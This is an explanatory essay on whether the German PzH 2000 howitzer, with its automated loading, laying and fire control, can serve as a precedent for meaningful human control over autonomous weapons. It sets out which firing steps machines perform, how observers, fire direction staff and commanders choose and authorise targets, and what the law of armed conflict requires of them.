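# The PzH 2000 howitzer as a precedent for human control over autonomous weapons

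## What would make an existing gun a precedent for limits on autonomous weapons?

The Panzerhaubitze 2000 (PzH 2000) is a German self-propelled howitzer, a tracked vehicle with a 155 mm gun in an armoured turret. It entered service in 1998 and has since fought in Afghanistan and Ukraine. Its maker, KNDS, says on its product page, *PzH 2000*, that it has built more than 360 of them and that the armed forces of eight nations use the gun. It fires up to ten rounds a minute, and the longest-ranged of its usual shells can reach targets 54 km away.

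Machinery does much of the work inside the turret. An electric loader takes shells from a 60-round magazine, sets their fuzes and feeds them into the gun. Drives point the barrel in the direction and at the elevation that the ballistic calculation requires. After every round, the system checks the barrel's position and corrects it if necessary, according to FAS's *PzH 2000 (Panzerhaubitze 2000)*, an American reference page. Shephard Media's *Germany to gain artillery upgrade* notes that the crew of five still loads the propellant charges by hand, but KNDS nonetheless advertises the howitzer as "automated, autonomous". The howitzer is not an autonomous weapon under the definitions that dominate the diplomatic debate.

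The PzH 2000 can automate a great deal without any machine on board searching for targets, because it mostly delivers indirect fire. Its crew shoots at targets it cannot see, using coordinates that someone else supplies. In the German army, as the Bundeswehr's *Artillery* explains, observers move with the forward troops, while radars and drones search for targets further off. A digital radio network called ADLER carries the target data back to the guns. The fire command sent to a gun states the target, the ammunition, the number of rounds and the timing. Observers then watch where the shells land and correct the aim.

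### The terms of the debate

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Much of their vocabulary comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of a March 2016 meeting of 20 states and 14 independent experts, singles out two "critical functions" of a weapon, which are selecting a target (including searching for, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it. An autonomous weapon system performs both without human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon system may automate many other functions, but it engages only targets that a person has selected. The PzH 2000 is semi-autonomous in this sense when it fires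 ordinary shells at coordinates from a fire command.

A second vocabulary describes the human's position relative to a control loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot engage until a person acts. A human on the loop supervises and can interrupt, and a human out of the loop does neither. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, report the complaint that this is "a crude distinction", because a person may decide in the moment of attack or much earlier, when programming the system. They point to a finer scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At one end, a person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack. Further along, a person picks from a program's list of targets, and near the far end the program selects the target and leaves the human a short time to veto it. These arrangements all involve a human,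 but they differ in how much the human decides.

"Meaningful human control" is an attempt to define how much human control over weapons is enough. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase for the idea that people must have sufficient knowledge, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. Many states like the idea but disagree on what it requires. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that no single standard could fit every weapon, and gives two examples. A frigate's defences may select and engage incoming missiles by themselves and still remain under human control, provided that the crew switches on this mode only briefly and on the open sea. For an AI-assisted gun on a tank in a city, a person who understands the situation would have to trigger every shell. A howitzer fits neither example well, because people order its fire but the ones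 closest to the trigger do not see the target.

### Why function matters more than sophistication

Sauer explains that a computerised howitzer can count as less autonomous than much older weapons because autonomy depends on which steps of the targeting cycle a machine performs, however advanced the machine is. In this cycle, a force finds, fixes, tracks, selects and engages a target, then assesses the result. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives at it, completes the cycle alone and so counts as autonomous, although its task is very narrow. The Phalanx and Patriot air-defence systems can also fire without human input, and armies used such systems for decades before anyone connected them with machine learning.

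Some governments tried early on to keep such defences out of the talks by calling them "automatic" and reserving "autonomous" for something more advanced. The attempt failed because engineers have no agreed boundary between the two words, and all three speakers in the ICRC meeting's session on definitions agreed that no clear line exists. The distinction would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can count tanks but cannot tell from the outside how far a weapon depends on human input. Sauer (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces*, adds that armies can fit old weapons with new software, so a list of autonomous and non-autonomous hardware would soon be out of date. The PzH 2000 is classed as semi-autonomous because of how armies use it now, and that classification could change.

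Some participants at the ICRC meeting thought this functional approach too broad to regulate with, since it includes existing defences that states regard as lawful. One wanted to judge autonomy at the level of the complete weapon system rather than by particular functions. These objections matter little here, because the PzH 2000 falls outside the class on the broad definition and on any narrower one. A speaker at the same meeting raised a harder point, that the human role in the rest of the targeting process also affects whether a weapon is acceptable, and that problems arise when machines take over too many of the tasks in that process. Sauer deliberately does not address the earlier stages of the targeting cycle. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the draft text under discussion in the CCW has the same gap, because its description of autonomous weapons would not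 cover AI software that helps people choose targets. That is a serious omission for a gun that receives all its targets from elsewhere.

### Four stages of automation

A model from research on human factors, older than the weapons debate, helps to fill the gap. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divide a task into four stages:

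1. gathering information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
4. carrying the action out

Designers can automate each of a task's four stages to a different degree. In artillery, observers, radars and drones gather information about possible targets. Soldiers and staff interpret it, and a commander decides whether to attack a target and with what. The gun carries out the attack. On this account, most of the PzH 2000's automation is in the last stage.

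How the model applies, though, depends on what one takes the task to be. Hitting a given set of coordinates is also a task, with four stages of its own. The howitzer's navigation system establishes where the gun stands, its computer works out the ballistics and the required angles, and the drives move the barrel. The machine covers nearly all of this task, so KNDS can fairly speak of autonomy in navigation and fire control. People still carry out the larger task of deciding what to destroy. Specifying which task is meant clears up much of the confusion about "autonomous" artillery.

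Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A crew that no longer calculates or aims has a different job from earlier crews. It may understand less of what it is doing, or it may have more attention to give to it. A list of the automated steps is therefore not enough to establish what the remaining human contributes.

### Three meanings of "precedent"

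If people have chosen the targets of a highly automated gun since 1998, that arrangement might be called a precedent for newer weapons. "Precedent" can mean a legal precedent, a military practice that sets the standard, or a piece of evidence, and the gun would have to meet a different test for each.

A legal precedent would need a treaty rule or a rule of customary international law. A treaty was still possible when SIPRI reviewed the question in September 2025 and advised states that want an instrument to build on the CCW group's draft. Custom requires consistent practice by states and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits the practice. Bode and Huelss conclude that even the extensive American use of armed drones meets neither requirement. For the PzH 2000, the main problem is showing the belief. Armies that operate the gun leave target selection to people, but they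 had no alternative when engineers designed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s, because it carried nothing that could find a target at 30 km. Their practice is therefore poor evidence of what states think the law demands. It could become a legal precedent only if governments said that the law requires them to keep people in this role, and continued to do so after software made it optional.

Bode and Huelss are more interested in standards that arise without any law. They argue that most research on international norms looks at open deliberation, in which campaigners and diplomats debate what is right, but that norms also grow out of patterned practice, meaning how armies develop, test, train with and use a weapon. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well within an organisation. A procedure that seems efficient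 can become normal and later come to seem right. In a shorter article, Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined rules that states had agreed on. Their later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, applies the argument to air defence, where decades of use have already shaped what counts as meaningful human control.

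The 2018 article outlines a research programme and makes it plausible that practice sets standards, but it does not measure this effect. Applying its argument to the PzH 2000 would require evidence of influence, such as a later design, a training manual or a diplomatic statement that treats the howitzer's division of work as normal. Long service alone would not be enough. It would also be unclear which standard the gun had set, since people could learn from it that humans choose targets and machines aim, or that a crew may fire at coordinates it cannot check. Bode and Huelss worry that practice can quietly lower the requirement for human control in this second way, so calling the gun a precedent in their sense would not endorse it.

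The evidential meaning of "precedent" is the most modest, and the most promising for this gun. The ICRC has stressed that experience with existing weapons can show where the limits on autonomy should lie and what kind of human control is necessary. For example, a speaker at its 2016 meeting described C-RAM, a system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. One reply to a question about the risk to civilians was that there had been no reports of "collateral-damage" incidents in 11 years. That record is useful, but it depends on who was reporting, and it comes from a system that operated for limited periods under a commander who could switch it off.

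For the PzH 2000 to count as evidence, its record would have to show who selected the targets, what those people knew, what went wrong, and whether human selection prevented errors. Merel Ekelhof, who has interviewed practitioners about targeting, explains in the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* why none of this can be assumed. The idea of meaningful human control supposes that people control today's weapons, so some states look to current practice to define it. Her example is an F-16 pilot who drops satellite-guided bombs through cloud on a compound that others have approved as a target. The pilot never sees the target and makes no legal assessment of it. Ekelhof argues that control exists but is spread across an organisation. The same could well be true of a howitzer, in which case the evidence would concern the whole chain of people behind the gun and would apply only to new weapons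 with a comparable chain.

### A precedent that nobody has cited

No state, scholar or campaign is known to have cited the PzH 2000 by name as a model for human control over autonomous weapons. The ICRC's 2016 meeting instead dealt with missile defences, protective systems for vehicles, sentry guns, loitering munitions and sensor-fused munitions, which are shells or submunitions that search a small area for a target themselves. Guns like the PzH 2000 can fire such shells, so the debate has covered some of their ammunition but not the guns. Bode and Huelss's sample of systems ranges from the Dutch Goalkeeper naval gun to the Russian Uran-9 combat vehicle but includes no howitzer. Sauer, writing in 2018 about what the German armed forces should do, mentions their Patriot batteries and certain sea mines as weapons that might need an exception.

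Analysts may leave out the PzH 2000 for the innocent reason that they are looking for weapons with autonomy in the critical functions, and a howitzer that waits for coordinates doesn't qualify. Even Sauer's proposal for Germany would allow more autonomy than the PzH 2000 has. Software could select a target as long as a human operator approved it before the attack, and defences against incoming munitions would have more freedom.

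The gun's absence from the literature counts against it as a precedent in law or practice, because both kinds depend on other people having noticed it. The claim that the gun is useful evidence can survive without citations, but the literature offers no ready-made defence of it. The case for the PzH 2000 as a precedent is an inference from general claims about existing automated weapons, chiefly the ICRC's view that experience with them is instructive, and those claims were made without discussing this gun.

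## Which steps of firing does the PzH 2000 carry out by itself?

Once a PzH 2000 receives a fire command, the process of firing a shell at the coordinates is mostly automated, but a soldier still has to load the propelling charge for every round. The table below lists the steps in one fire mission. Its last column places each step in the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, for the narrow task of hitting given coordinates.

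| Step | Who or what does it | Stage in the task of hitting given coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the fire command | Data radio; the gun commander reads it on a screen | Gathering information |
| Establishing where the gun is and where it points | Navigation system | Gathering information |
| Working out direction and elevation | Fire-control computer, or a command post outside the gun | Analysing information and choosing an action |
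| Laying the barrel | Electric drives | Carrying out the action |
| Fetching the shell, setting the fuze, ramming | Automatic loader | Carrying out the action |
| Inserting the charge and working the breech | A soldier | Carrying out the action |
| Measuring the shell's speed at the muzzle | Radar | Gathering information |
| Correcting the aim for the next round | Fire-control computer and electric drives | Analysing information and carrying out the action |

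### From the fire command to a pointed barrel

In the German army, the platoon commander's fire commands appear on a screen at the gun commander's station in the turret. Dutch Defence Press described the equipment in June 2002, after the German artillery school demonstrated the howitzer to journalists. One radio carries data between the gun and the ADLER network. A second radio carries speech between the platoon commander and the guns, so a gun commander who doubts an order can ask about it.

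According to FAS, a command post can send the howitzer the target's position and the type of ammunition, and the gun's own computer then works out where to point the barrel. Alternatively, the command post can do the calculation and transmit finished laying data, which the drives follow. The howitzer's much-advertised independence in fire control therefore applies only to the first method, since in the second the gun does no analysis of its own before the first round.

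The onboard computer needs the gun's position and the direction of its barrel for the calculation. According to the trade website Army Technology, a unit on the cradle that holds the barrel determines direction, position and height above sea level. The navigation system combines satellite positioning with readings from the vehicle's own sensors, and KNDS says it also works without GPS. The crew can therefore stop at a place that nobody has surveyed or prepared and be ready to fire within 30 seconds.

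In older versions of the howitzer, a computer called MICMOS calculates the gun's direction and elevation from its position, the target's position, and data on the ammunition and the weather. According to Dutch Defence Press, the German army's original requirements asked for "autonomous" determination of the gun's position, "semiautonomous" calculation of fire commands and "automatic" laying. Here "autonomous" meant only that the vehicle could find its own position without outside help.

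Electric drives then turn the turret and raise or lower the barrel at a top speed of more than 200 mils (11.25 degrees) a second. At that speed, the turret takes about eight seconds to turn 90 degrees and 16 to face the opposite way, plus a little time to accelerate and stop. The barrel can move through its full range, from 2.5 degrees below the horizontal to 65 above it, in six seconds. The designers chose electric motors over hydraulic ones to protect the crew, because a fragment that cuts a hydraulic line can spray burning oil around the compartment.

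### The shell is automatic, the charge is not

The automatic loader takes a shell of the type specified in the fire command from the magazine in the middle of the hull. During loading, a device sets the fuze by induction, sending the setting through a magnetic field. A compressed-air rammer then drives the shell into the barrel.

The PzH 2000 cannot recognise shell types by itself, so its loader relies on a computer record of which type lies in each position of the magazine. The magazine may hold high-explosive, smoke and long-range shells, as well as SMArt 155, a shell that searches for its own target. The crew must enter the types, presumably while filling the magazine, so part of the human contribution to a fire mission comes before anyone has named a target. Army Technology reports that two people can load 60 shells and enter the ammunition data within 12 minutes. A wrong entry could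 stay in the record for hours before the loader delivered a smoke shell instead of an explosive one, or the reverse.

The propellant is separate from the shell and usually consists of up to six modules. More modules make the shell fly faster and farther. One soldier prepares the charge, places it in the barrel behind the shell and operates the breech, the block that closes the barrel's rear end. The round is then ready to fire. The breech mechanism is partly automatic, and a built-in magazine supplies the primers that ignite the charge.

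Some descriptions of the gun leave this soldier out. Army Recognition's *Germany unveils new PzH 2000 A4 155mm howitzer with advanced fire control* (2025) credits the howitzer with "a fully automatic loading system", and other accounts call its loading completely automated. Both descriptions are wrong for the guns in service. They probably derive from the more exact wording of the manufacturer, KNDS, which advertises a "fully automated projectile loading system". The projectile is only the shell, without the propellant. Army Recognition also lists an automated ammunition loading system among the features expected in a future version, which suggests that current guns lack one. The caption to a Military.com video, *Firing Inside the German PzH 2000*, identifies the one visible crew member as the assistant gunner, who is loading the propellant by hand.

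This manual step makes every round depend on a person. If the soldier stops handling charges, the gun stops firing after the round already in the barrel, whatever the network or the computer transmits. The soldier's task was never a check on the decision to fire, although it can look like a stronger form of human control than a button pressed once to start a mission. The requirements for the gun concerned range, rate of fire, protection and crew size, and later proposals to automate the charge treat handling it as a mechanical job. The work also gives the soldier little basis for judging whether to fire, because the number of modules roughly indicates how far the shell will go, but not who or what the target is.

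This step therefore requires this person's physical effort but not their judgement. Anyone who counts every human in the firing sequence as a safeguard would overestimate human control over the PzH 2000 at this step.

### How fast the sequence runs

The German army asked for a burst of three rounds in ten seconds, and KNDS still quotes that figure. The best documented results come from firing trials in October 1997 with an improved loader. According to Army Technology, the gun fired 12 rounds in 59.74 seconds and 20 rounds in one minute and 47 seconds, roughly one round every five seconds in both cases. In that time the loader delivers a shell, the soldier inserts a charge and closes the breech, the gun fires, and the drives return the barrel to its proper position. A soldier who loads 20 charges in under two minutes has no time to think about the target, even with full information about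 it.

Trial results overstate the rate of fire a crew can sustain. FAS lists ten rounds in a single minute, eight a minute for three minutes, and three a minute until the ammunition runs out. At three a minute, a full magazine lasts 20 minutes. Crews fire in short bursts mostly to protect themselves, because enemy radar can locate a gun from its shells. The crew can move off within 30 seconds of finishing a mission.

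Automation also reduced the number of people at the guns. A German battalion had 24 M109s, the American howitzer that the PzH 2000 replaced, each with a crew of eight. With 18 new guns and crews of five, the number of crew members in a battalion fell from 192 to 90, for what the artillery school considered the same effect. Crews now spend their time on screens, charges and ammunition records, whereas earlier crews also lifted shells and turned handwheels.

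### Several shells from one gun, landing together

The PzH 2000 can also fire several rounds one after another so that they land at almost the same moment, a technique called multiple round simultaneous impact. It exists because people take cover after the first explosion. The RCH 155, a newer howitzer with the same gun and no one in its turret, can do this too. Valpolini, in *Krauss-Maffei Wegmann*, reports the manufacturer's explanation that the system varies the elevation from round to round and times the shots accordingly.

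The principle follows from simple ballistics. Without air resistance, a shell that leaves the barrel at speed *v* and elevation *θ* lands at a distance

*R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*

after a flight lasting

*t* = 2*v* sin(*θ*) / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The value of sin(2*θ*) is the same for *θ* and for 90° − *θ*, so a flat path and a steep one reach the same spot. Take a shell with a speed of 500 metres a second and a target 20 km away. An elevation of about 26 degrees will reach the target, and so will one of about 64 degrees. The flat path takes 44 seconds and the steep one 92. A gun that fires the steep shot first and the flat one about 47 seconds later will land both together. Changing the number of charge modules changes *v* and opens up further pairs of paths, so more shells can join in. Real calculations must include air resistance, which is why this is a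 job for a computer.

Valpolini reports that the RCH 155 can land six rounds together at 25 to 27 km, but only two or three at 40 km. Near the limit of the gun's range, fewer combinations of charge and elevation reach the target. Germany requires all the rounds to arrive within two seconds, a stricter standard than NATO's.

Because the technique lands all the shells within two seconds, the last has left the barrel long before an observer sees the first explode. A person supervising the fire therefore cannot use the first impact to correct the later shots. Someone could order the gun to stop partway through the sequence, but only on information unrelated to where the shells land. If the coordinates were wrong, the gun would fire the whole salvo at the wrong place.

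### Smaller crews and broken machines

Sources disagree on how few people can operate the gun. Army Technology puts the minimum in automatic mode at two. Dutch Defence Press puts it at three (the commander, the driver and one soldier who loads and aims), and FAS also considers three sufficient. KNDS lists the crew as "3 + 2 (backup)". The figure of two may leave out the driver, who has no part in firing once the vehicle has stopped. Even in a crew of two, one person would have to handle the charges.

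The two backup soldiers are there because the machinery can fail, as loading mechanisms did under heavy use in Ukraine. Most automatic functions have at least one fallback. If the automatic laying system breaks down, the gunner can aim semi-automatically by controlling the drives personally. The next fallback is manual control, and the last is an optical and mechanical system that works without the electronics. The automatic loader also has semi-automatic and manual modes. The rammer needs compressed air, but if the compressor fails, the stored air is enough to ram every shell on board.

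In these modes, the crew does much more of the work by hand but gains no more control over what the howitzer hits. A gunner who turns the barrel by hand still turns it to angles that follow from someone else's coordinates. The number of manual steps is therefore a poor measure of how much a weapon's crew decides, and the comparison with more automated weapons should not rest on it.

Direct fire, in which the crew aims at something it can see, is the exception. According to KNDS, the gun's direct-aiming optics have a range of up to 2 km. The commander can point out a target using a periscope with a night channel and a laser rangefinder, while the gunner aims through a separate sight. In this mode the howitzer works much like a tank, and the people in the turret find, identify and choose the target as well as attack it. Direct fire is a last-minute defence for a gun whose normal targets are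 tens of kilometres away. The automation is largely the same in both modes, so much of the crew's usual distance from the choice of target comes from indirect fire.

### Why a ballistic calculation can be checked

An army can let a computer aim a howitzer with some confidence because it can check the computer's answer. The physics of a shell's flight is well known, and two computers given the same inputs should produce the same result. The command post and the gun can both do the calculation, so either result could be used to check the other.

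Instruments can measure most of the inputs. The navigation system supplies the gun's position and direction, and sensors monitor the temperature of the chamber in which the charge burns. The speed of the shell as it leaves the barrel matters most. In the formula above, the range depends on the square of the speed, so a shell that is one per cent too slow falls about two per cent short, or some 600 metres at a range of 30 km. Air resistance alters the exact figure, but an error of this size could still put a shell on the wrong side of a village. The PzH 2000 therefore carries a radar that measures the speed of the shells it fires, and Army Technology confirms that the computer uses the result in its calculation. Each measurement can only improve the accuracy of later shells.

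On a test range, anyone can also measure how far a shell flew and how far its crater is from the aiming point. In May 2001, during firings for the Greek army, the howitzer fired 20 long-range South African shells, and all flew further than 40 km. Such results are easier to reuse because the PzH 2000's barrel follows a common specification that France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States agreed on for 155 mm guns.

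If a shell lands in the wrong place, engineers can look for the cause in the position data, the charge, the weather report or the software, correct it and fire again. A crew that has stopped doing the arithmetic loses some understanding of it, a side effect of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues warned about, but the crew can still notice errors in the arithmetic by seeing where the shells land.

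Miss distance is the gap between the impact and the coordinates, so measuring it cannot show whether the coordinates are right. If they belong to the wrong building, a perfect shot will destroy that building and the measured error will be zero. None of the gun's instruments can detect this mistake; only someone with knowledge of the target can. This limit matters for anything the howitzer might be a precedent for. In combat, even measuring the miss distance depends on somebody seeing the shell land.

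Moving targets also complicate the calculation. KNDS states that the PzH 2000 can engage them on land and water, and the manufacturer told Valpolini that its software allows massed fire on, for example, a column of tanks. If the shells are in the air for 45 seconds, a column travelling at 30 km/h covers 375 metres before they arrive, so the gun must be aimed at where the vehicles are expected to be. Ballistics can't predict what the drivers will do, and even a flawless calculation will fail if the column turns off the road. The fire-control problem therefore includes some of the uncertainty about the target, although people have still chosen what to shoot at.

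### A new computer, and perhaps a smaller crew

The newest version of the howitzer, the A4, appeared in public in Munich on 19 November 2025 (Fiorenza, *First Leopard 2A8s, PzH 2000 A4 rolled out*, Janes). According to a KNDS press release (2025), Germany has ordered 22 guns as part of replacing equipment it gave to Ukraine, and the first deliveries are scheduled for May 2026.

The main change in the A4 is a new computer, Centurion, which has far more computing power. It replaces MICMOS, whose technology dates from the 1980s and 1990s, according to an article in the trade magazine EDR On-Line that the forum user theoderich quotes in *Bundeswehr modernisiert PzH2000 und MLRS*. The A4 can also program Vulcano, a long-range guided shell, although the howitzer's electronics remain partly analogue. The A4 automates the same steps as its predecessors, and soldiers still load the charges.

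The A5, which KNDS is developing as the upgrade for existing German guns, could change that. According to the same article, published before the A4's roll-out, the A5 was due in under three years. It would have new sensors, a better autoloader, an improved laying system and fully digital electronics, with standard interfaces so that armies could add equipment more easily. Germany, the Netherlands and Lithuania were preparing a joint request for an offer, and Militarnyi's *KNDS Deutschland Developing New Version of PzH 2000 Self-Propelled Howitzer* adds that Italy, Croatia, Hungary and Greece had shown interest.

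No announced feature of the A5 selects targets, but its standard interfaces are relevant to Sauer's point that new software can change what an old weapon is. Adding a function to a vehicle takes considerable engineering when its electronics are partly analogue and specific to one supplier. With standard interfaces, an army could much more easily connect software that recommends targets, and the barrel, drives and loader would look the same.

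Reports differ on the future size of the crew. Shephard Media expects more automation in the flow of ammunition to cut it from five people to three. In the EDR article that theoderich quotes, the three-person crew is only an option for each country, and a contested one. Armies keep five people in the vehicle so that they can continue firing if the autoloader fails, and a smaller crew would have to be able to do the same. An improved autoloader might still handle only the shells. Fiorenza's *Future Artillery 2024* describes a separate plan, presented at a conference in Paris in May 2024, to add an automatic charge loader. This is one of several changes that could keep the PzH 2000 in service until 2040 or 2050.

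The RCH 155 already measures out and loads its own charges, so the technology exists. If armies fit it to the PzH 2000, soldiers will lose the last task they must perform by hand for every round, and a single order could fire a whole series of shots. Little judgement would be lost, because the soldier who handles the charge knows little about the target, but there would no longer be a guarantee that somebody in the turret has to act again before each shot. An army that values this guarantee would have to include a dedicated confirmation step in the requirements for the upgrade.

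## Who decides that the gun fires, and what does that person know?

A soldier in the turret of a PzH 2000 has to act before every shot, but in indirect fire the crew only releases the round. Other people choose the target and authorise the attack on it. Mike de Meijer, a captain in the Dutch artillery, told Vrijsen (2026) for *Pantserhouwitser PzH2000NL* that gunners receive only a fire mission with coordinates and do not know what they are firing at. The people who know more about the target are elsewhere, and some of them do not see it either.

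### From the observer to the turret

A fire mission usually starts with somebody who can see the target. In the German army this is often a Joint Fire Support Team, which combines artillery observers, mortar observers and air controllers. *Indirect Fire* (Dullum, Fulmer and colleagues, 2017), a technical study for the ICRC, describes the "call for fire" that an observer sends. The call opens with the observer's identity and a warning that a mission is coming. It then gives the target's location, describes the target and proposes a way to attack it. The description covers the target's size and protection, for example infantry in trenches with overhead cover. In many armies it also covers civilians and protected buildings nearby.

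The observer has the best chance of noticing that a target is the wrong one, and can withhold the request, correct the fire or call for it to stop. But the quality of the information varies, because some observers measure the location with a laser rangefinder and others estimate it with a map, binoculars and a compass. Most armies also accept calls for fire from any soldier, including one who has never learned the procedure. The command post then has to take extra care to establish where friendly troops and civilians are.

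The request goes to a fire direction centre, a small staff near the guns that uses the target's location to calculate the direction and elevation at which to aim them. These soldiers work from the observer's description and a map. In some armies they can overrule the observer's choice of shell and fuze, because they know what ammunition is left and where neighbouring units are. In other armies the observer orders the fire and is responsible for how the guns engage the target.

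Authorisation is a separate step. According to Dullum and colleagues, every request needs some form of approval, usually from the operations centre of the unit fighting in the area, typically a battalion. The staff there track friendly positions and approve, deny or modify the fire. If the danger to civilians is particularly high, they may pass the decision to a higher headquarters. The approving commander can refuse the attack, but often has only the observer's report of what the target is. The study describes Western practice in general, and German procedures may differ in detail.

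Time limits how thorough the checks before firing can be. Before a planned attack, staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and obtain formal clearance. But artillery mostly fires in support of troops already in combat, when the observer can make a shorter estimate and does not need formal clearance.

In the German army, the ADLER network connects these people. HENSOLDT's *TARANIS ADLER sensor-to-shooter networking*, a supplier's page, dates the network's three versions to 1995, 2006 and 2020. The company's products link reconnaissance vehicles, fire support coordination cells and weapons. Army Guide's *ADLER II*, a trade directory entry, lists decision support for indirect fire among the second version's main strengths, so the network may influence a decision as well as transmit it. The Dutch howitzers have a similar radio link to a fire direction centre. Hercules (2002), in *De Panzerhaubitze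 2000 en het wapensysteemmanagement*, an article by the colonel who managed the Dutch purchase, says the gun can go from driving to firing in 30 seconds, while the older M109 needed four minutes. The faster response helps troops under attack, but it also removes most of the time somebody would have to reconsider.

By the time the fire command reaches the gun commander's screen, it no longer includes most of the reasons for the attack. The commander can check whether the gun has the right ammunition and can question the order by radio. The commander could recognise a few unlawful orders from the shell and fuze alone. Dutch gunners told Vrijsen, for example, that phosphorus shells must never burst above the ground because this would violate the Geneva Conventions. The Dutch army no longer keeps such shells, even in its war reserves. But the commander cannot tell from the coordinates whether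 the target is a school.

The crew's right to refuse is therefore narrower in practice than in law. Germany's Soldiers Act forbids soldiers to obey an order that would involve a crime, but those who obey are culpable only if they recognise the crime or if it is obvious from the circumstances known to them. A crew that knows only coordinates can rarely tell that an order is criminal. De Meijer says that gunners are aware of comrades who urgently need their help, and this pushes them towards firing. They may learn the result much later, if at all. Ramon van Beek, a Dutch non-commissioned officer who fired hundreds of shells in Afghanistan, still has a shell fragment that a soldier from a rescued patrol brought back for him.

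### Who or what releases the round?

Vrijsen gives the most detailed public account of the last second before a shot. The loader puts the propellant into the barrel with the right hand, then presses a button with the same hand to close the breech, and the gun fires immediately. The loader's two actions take barely a second, and a loader who hesitates can lose the hand.

Vrijsen does not explain what triggers the shot. Closing the breech might fire the gun automatically, or the gunner or commander might press a firing button immediately afterwards. Dutch Defence Press reports only that the round is ready to fire once the soldier has operated the breech, which fits both possibilities. Public sources from the Bundeswehr, the Dutch army and KNDS do not establish which is correct, or which interlocks (devices that block a shot under unsafe conditions) apply. The PzH 2000 almost certainly has one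 that prevents firing with an open breech, but this is an inference from ordinary gun design.

Singapore has published more about a different howitzer. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet on Singapore Self-Propelled Howitzer Gun Barrel Standard Operating Procedures* explains that the gun commander and both loaders can each press an emergency stop button to halt the barrel or other moving parts in the turret. The button protects the crew from the machinery. A soldier could perhaps use it to interrupt a fire mission, but the reason to do so would have to come from elsewhere.

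The missing detail is whether closing the breech fires the gun or the gun commander has a separate firing button, which would matter to anyone who cites the howitzer as a weapon with a human in the loop. If closing the breech fires the gun, the loader's button is in effect the trigger, and the loader is the busiest member of the crew and one of the least informed. A separate button would let the commander, who has a screen and a radio, hold back each round. The crew would know no more about the target under either arrangement.

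### One authorisation, ten rounds

The German artillery school gives ten rounds in a minute as its example of a fire command. Hercules describes such a burst, fired between moves, as the gun's normal way of fighting. Such a mission involves one choice of target, one authorisation and ten releases. The loader handles ten charges, but nobody has to reconsider the attack before each round.

Suppose the gun fires ten rounds at six-second intervals and each flies for 45 seconds. When the first shell lands, the gun has already fired eight. It fires the ninth three seconds after that landing and the tenth six seconds later. An observer who sees the first shell hit the wrong house could therefore prevent at most the last two shots, and only if the order to stop reached the turret almost instantly. On a steeper trajectory with a flight time of 90 seconds, the gun would fire all ten before the first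 one landed.

When a whole battery fires, one request covers many more shells. Dullum and colleagues describe a typical salvo as three to six rounds from each gun, or 24 to 48 shells from eight guns. One request can cover even more when an enemy is about to overrun a position. The defenders can then call for "final protective fire", and in some armies the guns keep firing until the defenders end the mission or the ammunition runs out.

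Observers have long used a method that adds a human check between the authorisation and the full salvo. One gun fires a single round, the observer reports how far it fell from the target, and the gun corrects its aim until the shells land close enough for all the guns to fire. Many armies consider a first round good if it lands within 400 metres. If civilians are near the target, the observer can have this round placed a safe distance away. Because the observer compares the explosion with the target itself, the method can reveal wrong coordinates, which the gun's own instruments cannot detect. It does not help if the observer has mistaken a farm for a command post, because each correction then brings the shells closer to the farm.

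A trial round warns the enemy, so confident forces often skip it and fire the full salvo immediately, although many would not do so with civilians nearby. According to Vrijsen, trial rounds no longer suit modern war because the distances are too great and there is too little time. More precise ammunition and better location data make up for some of the lost accuracy, but they do not replace the pause after the trial round, when somebody looked at the target again.

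### What the law requires, and of whom

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Its most specific duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must refrain from any attack likely to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they expect.

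In a fire mission, these duties apply most clearly to the commander who approves the attack, but also to an observer with authority to order fire and to staff who choose the ammunition. Dullum and colleagues give a similar checklist for artillery. Someone must positively identify the target, find the rule of engagement that permits the attack, estimate the incidental harm and obtain clearance. Ideally, someone also knows the "pattern of life" around the target, such as when people come and go.

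The gun crew cannot perform these checks, and in the ordinary sense of the words it does not plan or decide upon the attack. The article still applies to the crew, because a further paragraph requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, and does not limit this duty to planners. If a crew hears over the radio that civilians have entered the area, it cannot lawfully carry on just because its screen still shows the mission. Mostly, though, the crew obeys the law by setting the ordered fuze, loading the ordered charge, reporting doubts and stopping when told to.

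The ten-round mission is not a legal problem in itself. At the 2016 ICRC meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36 accepted that one "attack" may involve many uses of force against several objects. But he insisted that an attack needs limits in space and time, because a commander who approves too much at once cannot assess what will happen to civilians. Ten shells on one position within a minute are well within any sensible limits. Final protective fire is harder to keep within a time limit, because nobody knows at the start how long it will last.

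The duty to stop an attack can be fulfilled only if someone can see that something has changed. According to Vrijsen, Dutch guns in Afghanistan were not allowed to fire without "eyes on target", which meant that somebody had to watch through binoculars, from a cockpit or by drone, and the mission stopped if civilians came into view. The battle of Chora in 2007 calls into question how firm this rule was. Hercules had taken such observation for granted in 2002. Vrijsen expects that observation would probably no longer be standard in a war with Russia, because of the distances and the strength of the enemy, although drones or satellites may take over the task. The duty to stop still exists when fire is unobserved, but the commander and the crew may never receive the information that would require them to stop.

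### Does the chain meet a test of meaningful control?

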